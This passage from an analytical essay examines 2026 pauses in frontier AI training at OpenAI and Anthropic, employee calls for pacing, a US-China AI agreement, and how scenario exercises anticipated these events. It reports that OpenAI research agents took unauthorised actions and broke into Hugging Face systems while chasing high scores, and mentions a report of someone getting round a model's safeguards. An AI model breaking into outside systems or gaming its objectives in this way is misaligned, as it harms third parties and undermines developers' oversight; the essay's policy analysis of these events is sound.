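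Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had told Axios that its safety guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's later account suggests that its own pause began soon after the July incidents, in which case it was already under way or over when Anthropic spoke to Axios. The two statements may be compatible, since Anthropic stopped less than OpenAI did, but outsiders who relied on the Axios statement would have misunderstood what was happening.

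On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects such as alignment.

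This case is the closest to Irving's limited pause, and the only one in which a lab acted before something went wrong. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial, because only a few months usually separate the leading US companies and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6–12 months. By those figures, the delay could use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12–23% of the lead over China.

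Anthropic paused even though it had dropped its promise to do so in February, as Firstpost reported. OpenAI still had such a promise, but seems to have paused before reaching its threshold. At least in these two cases, the written commitments were a poor guide to what the companies did.

### Calls for wider restraint

On 28 July, just over a week after OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face break-in, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They feared that AI systems that automate AI research could improve faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The signatories included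 Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party's support, but did not want a pause now.

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute and thousands of signatories asked all labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading lab did. The 2026 signatories asked for much less, but meeting their request would raise the chance that labs could carry out a pause if they ever agreed on one. Verification raised the leverage of a pause in the same way in the two-lab game.

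Some people in the industry said the statement caused the labs' summer pauses. This is doubtful, at least for OpenAI, which stopped its riskiest runs straight after the break-in. The break-in explains both that pause and much of the alarm behind the statement. The statement may have made it easier for each company to admit publicly that it had paused, but nobody has shown that it caused either pause.

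In September the leaders themselves proposed a slowdown. Amodei published an essay urging the industry to give safety measures time to catch up. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) describes new commitments from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. OpenAI did pause less than two weeks later, but because of an incident. Anthropic's November delay is more likely to have been an effect of the proposal, since Amodei announced it in a sequel to his September essay.

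Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, called the summer's pauses a good first step. But he told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions to slow down. His criticism also applies to the September pause, because outsiders could not have predicted when it would start or checked whether it should end.

### What the two governments agreed

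In late September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. The agreement is close to the back channel on rogue AI that players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had wanted, and is the clearest case of an exercise identifying a decision that governments later made. Condon does not suggest that RAND influenced the agreement, and we still don't know whether officials would use the channel quickly in an emergency.

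The understanding did not include a slowdown. Trump, who thinks fears about AI are overblown, said afterwards that the US would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot and would keep it that way. Earlier in the month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had argued instead that the US could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters".

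These reasons are in tension. A country with a long lead can use some of it to work on safety, as the US does under Plan C in the AI Futures Project's scenario, so Bessent's argument is stronger if the lead is short. The argument also applies only to pausing alone, not to offering China a mutual pause that each side could verify.

The same administration had forced two models off the market in June by restricting who could use them. That action is consistent with Trump's refusal in September to slow the development of new models, because it applied to finished ones. But an analyst who took it as evidence that the government was ready to order a training pause would have been wrong.

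### The case from investment

One argument against a longer pause is economic. Investors fund labs' training runs and safety research, and expect better models in return. A lab that stopped for a year would have little new to sell, so customers would move to its rivals and investors would stop funding it. It would then lose the computing power and staff it needed for safety work. If the whole industry stopped, investment might collapse and be slow to return.

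A pause now could also waste favorable conditions. American labs are ahead, several of their leaders admit that the danger is serious, and their current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study without a catastrophe. By the end of a pause, a less cautious lab might be ahead, and the public might refuse a second pause, as Bostrom warned.

The events of 2026 weaken only the strongest form of the first argument. Both companies were reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar stock market listings when Nolan wrote about their summer pauses, and in November Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Investors evidently tolerate a few weeks of partial restraint. They might react very differently to a year without a new model, so the argument still counts against the long pauses that tend to come out best in the timing models.

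The second argument seems weaker. If current models are informative to study and not yet very dangerous, safety researchers have a lot to gain from extra time with them. A pause would waste that opportunity if nobody used it to learn.

### Whether the right people decided for the expected reasons

| | What people had imagined | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A joint committee of company leaders and officials, or the president's security advisers | Each lab by itself, and the Commerce Department |
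| On what evidence | Signs of deception inside a lab, a capability threshold, or a deadly attack | Unauthorised actions by agents, and a report that somebody had got round a model's safeguards |
| How rivals mattered | A lab that pauses alone gives up the lead | Both labs paused briefly in the same summer |
| For how long | Months or years | Days or weeks |

The methods were most accurate about the general kind of incident. Scenario writers and exercise designers expected AI agents to act against instructions on computer systems outside their developers' control, and labs to argue about stopping as a result. The RAND exercise also included a delay before anyone knew who was responsible. In July the delay lasted days and nobody died, but the victim still noticed the attack before the lab that had built the agents connected them to it.

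The methods did worse at predicting who would decide. The formal vote in *AI 2027* brought companies and officials together, but separate organisations made the real decisions, and two of them were companies that disclosed their first pauses only weeks later. RAND's players played members of the Principals Committee, but in the June government intervention, a department acted through export controls. Anyone who listed decision points by imagining a White House meeting would probably have missed that one.

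The evidence was also less dramatic than in the stories. Redwood Research described OpenAI's agents as pursuing high scores, not a long-term scheme. This affects one of the leading questions in the conditional-trees study, about developers trying to shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power. OpenAI did deactivate the research prototype involved in the break-in, but on Redwood's description the case probably would not count. A forecaster who treated it as a yes would raise their estimate of extinction risk too much.

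The pauses can be reconciled with the two-lab game, in which each lab does better to continue whatever the other does. That game was about a year-long pause, and a lab that stops for two weeks gives up much less. The game also left out some private reasons to stop. A lab whose agents break into other people's systems may face lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, so pausing until the systems are more secure could benefit it even if no rival follows. Nolan saw signs of another motive, as the two companies seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without losing customers.

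The two summer pauses are not evidence of cooperation either. OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August and Anthropic on 1 September, after most of the stopped work had restarted. Unless the companies told each other privately, neither could have been responding to the other's pause, and similar incidents are enough to explain why both stopped. Irving's limited pause and the time-limited pause in the two-lab game can persuade a rival to follow only if the rival knows about them while they are happening.

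### Whether any pause altered the trajectory

OpenAI said that its new security standards had been very costly and had delayed frontier research, but it released Astra in early September, about two weeks after announcing the pause. Five days later it revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The pauses may have delayed some of this work by weeks, but they did not stop OpenAI's models from advancing quickly over the summer.

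A two-week delay that changes nothing else only makes later events happen two weeks later. A delay changes the outcome if people use the time to do something they would otherwise have done too late. The best-documented candidate from the July pause is the monitoring that OpenAI introduced. If that monitoring lasts for years, the pause will have high temporal leverage. The probability jump may still be small, because the break-in would have given OpenAI strong reasons to improve its monitoring even if training had continued.

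The Commerce Department's action is a better candidate for a critical juncture, but only for one outcome, the government's control over new releases. Its effect on the chance of a catastrophe is much harder to estimate. Government review could catch a dangerous model before release, but the July break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its models internally, so a check on releases would not have helped.

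Trump's refusal to slow AI development was probably not a missed turning point by Capoccia and Kelemen's standard, even though it came in the same week as a meeting with Xi and in the same month as the companies' own proposal. A slowdown was an option, and people close to the technology were asking for it, but there is no public evidence that the president seriously considered it. A counterfactual in which he agreed would have to change his view of the danger as well as his decision. Anyone who wanted a different answer in September would therefore have had to try to change that view earlier.
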